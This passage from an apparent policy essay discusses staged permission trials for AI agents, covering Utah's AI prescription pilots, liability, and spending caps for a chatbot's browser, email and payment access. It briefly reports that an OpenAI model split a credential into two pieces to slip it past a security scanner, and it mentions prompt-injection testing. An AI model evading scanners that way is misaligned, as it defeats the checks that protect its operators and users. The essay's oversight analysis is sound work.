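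When permission prompts are frequent, people look for ways to stop them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that an "always allow" button silently widens what the agent may do. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that software make clear whether an action can be undone and not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference.

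People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may just disagree with plans more often, but a company could still reasonably use hard limits for most actions and ask users only about those that matter.

### Who runs the trial, who pays and who is liable

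The developer can usually run a trial most easily, because it can see the logs and switch the feature off, but it also profits from an early release. A deployer such as a hospital can better observe what happens to patients, though it may lack technical staff, and its trial may be too small to reveal much. A regulator has no product to sell, but it may have few staff who can evaluate AI products.

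Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, argue for outside assessors, mainly to avoid conflicts of interest. Their framework assigns responsibilities to each party at every stage of a system's life. They applied it to a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. The early results were positive, but two cases aren't enough to show that outside assessment prevents harm. Outsiders may also lack access to important data.

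In Utah, the company runs and monitors the pilot at its own expense, the state approves the safety targets and audits the results, and outside reviewers examine records with patients' identities removed. This is sensible because the company pays for most of the evidence but can't decide alone that it is good enough.

During the pilot, every prescription goes out under a named physician's licence. Patients can still sue, and the company must either have malpractice insurance that covers the AI or be able to pay claims itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for physical harm in its terms of service. This ban addresses a problem with the earlier renewal pilot. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, was concerned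 that Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability for harm from its products, and that she saw no plans for an independent evaluation.

The physician's position gets harder as the pilot advances. In the third stage, the physician may be held responsible for ten prescriptions after reading only one of them. Making the company liable as well is fairer, and it gives the party that can change the system a reason to be careful.

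An insurer could be a useful check on the developer. It loses money if the trial widens too early, so it might insist on a spending cap or proof of monitoring. But it has no claims history for a new use, so its first premium will be partly a guess. It also has little reason to worry about harm that nobody will trace to the agent.

People outside the trial need protection too. A shop that receives a false order from a payment agent never agreed to take part, as the agent's 500 users did. The simplest rule is that the company pays for any mistake the agent makes during the trial, whoever it harms.

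### The browser, the email account and the payment card

The company in the running example could set these rules for its chatbot:

| Step | Allowed from the start | Allowed only in the trial | Forbidden for now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browser | Reading public pages in a session without private data | Filling in forms on listed sites | Entering passwords, running downloaded programs |
| Email | Drafting replies to text that the user pastes in | Reading the mailbox with the browser off, and sending approved messages to existing contacts | Mass mailings, permanent deletion, using the mailbox and browser together |
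| Payment card | Filling a basket for the user to pay for | Purchases of up to $50 a month from sellers that give refunds | Bank transfers, gift cards, subscriptions |

Reading public pages can go ahead at once because the worst likely result is a wrong answer, which the chatbot could already give. Mailbox access needs more care, since nobody can take back a leaked email. The company should first test the browser and mailbox together on dummy accounts, with testers planting hostile instructions in web pages. If the system passes, a small trial with real accounts can follow.

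Payments are the easiest to limit with numbers. If each of 500 users has a cap of $50 a month, the agent can't spend more than $25,000 a month, and the company can promise to refund every mistake. The cap has to apply to the monthly total, and the payment provider should enforce it. If the cap applied only to single purchases, an agent could get around it by splitting a $120 purchase into three, the way OpenAI's long-running model once split a credential into two pieces to get it past a security scanner.

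Suppose each purchase saves the user $1 of effort and a mistaken one wastes the whole spending cap. With a $50 cap, the agent is worthwhile if it makes a mistake less than once in 50 purchases, which takes about 150 purchases without a mistake to show. With a $500 cap, the rate must be below one in 500, which takes about 1,500 purchases without a mistake. 500 users would make that many in a month if each bought three things. If one of the 1,500 is a mistake, they show only that the rate is below about one in 320, so the cap stays at $50.

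Even a month without problems doesn't justify a $500 cap for everyone. People buy different things with $500, and fraudsters have more reason to interfere, so results from small purchases don't show how the agent would handle large ones. The company could first raise the cap for 50 users and keep the other 450 at $50. The agent could then spend at most $47,500 a month, compared with $250,000 if all 500 users had the higher cap. The company should stop the trial if instructions on a web page lead the agent to buy something or if the monitoring fails.

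### Slow harms, unmonitored copies and early widening

Trials of a few weeks can't detect harm that takes years to appear. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, which the board had learned about only after it began. The board warned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without a proper assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years, and they may have no adverse event to report. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) refused the request because a physician was still approving every renewal. It also noted that patients must see a physician at regular intervals. Those visits address part of the concern, but the physicians' approval protects patients only until the pilot's second phase.

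An email assistant could do slow harm too, for example by wrongly filing away a few important messages a month. The company could look for this by following some trial users for a year and comparing them with people who don't have the assistant. It would have to either let other users have the assistant during that year or delay the release until the year was over.

The scheme also depends on someone monitoring how the AI is used. A careful trial doesn't cover copies made from published weights, which other people can connect to a payment card without a spending cap, a log or a stop condition. Users of a monitored product can also weaken the scheme, as the Claude Code users did when they bypassed the product's permission checks.

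Finally, almost everyone involved has a reason to widen permissions early. The developer wants revenue, users want fewer interruptions, and a regulator may have a queue of applicants. In a presentation, the State of Utah asks for help evaluating about 40 new pilot proposals. Utah's requirement for written approval and its rule that a pilot can't advance after missing a target give some protection. The office can change the targets if the parties agree, and it made Doctronic's stricter. A company that runs its own trial can change its targets without asking anyone, and it earns more by making them easier.
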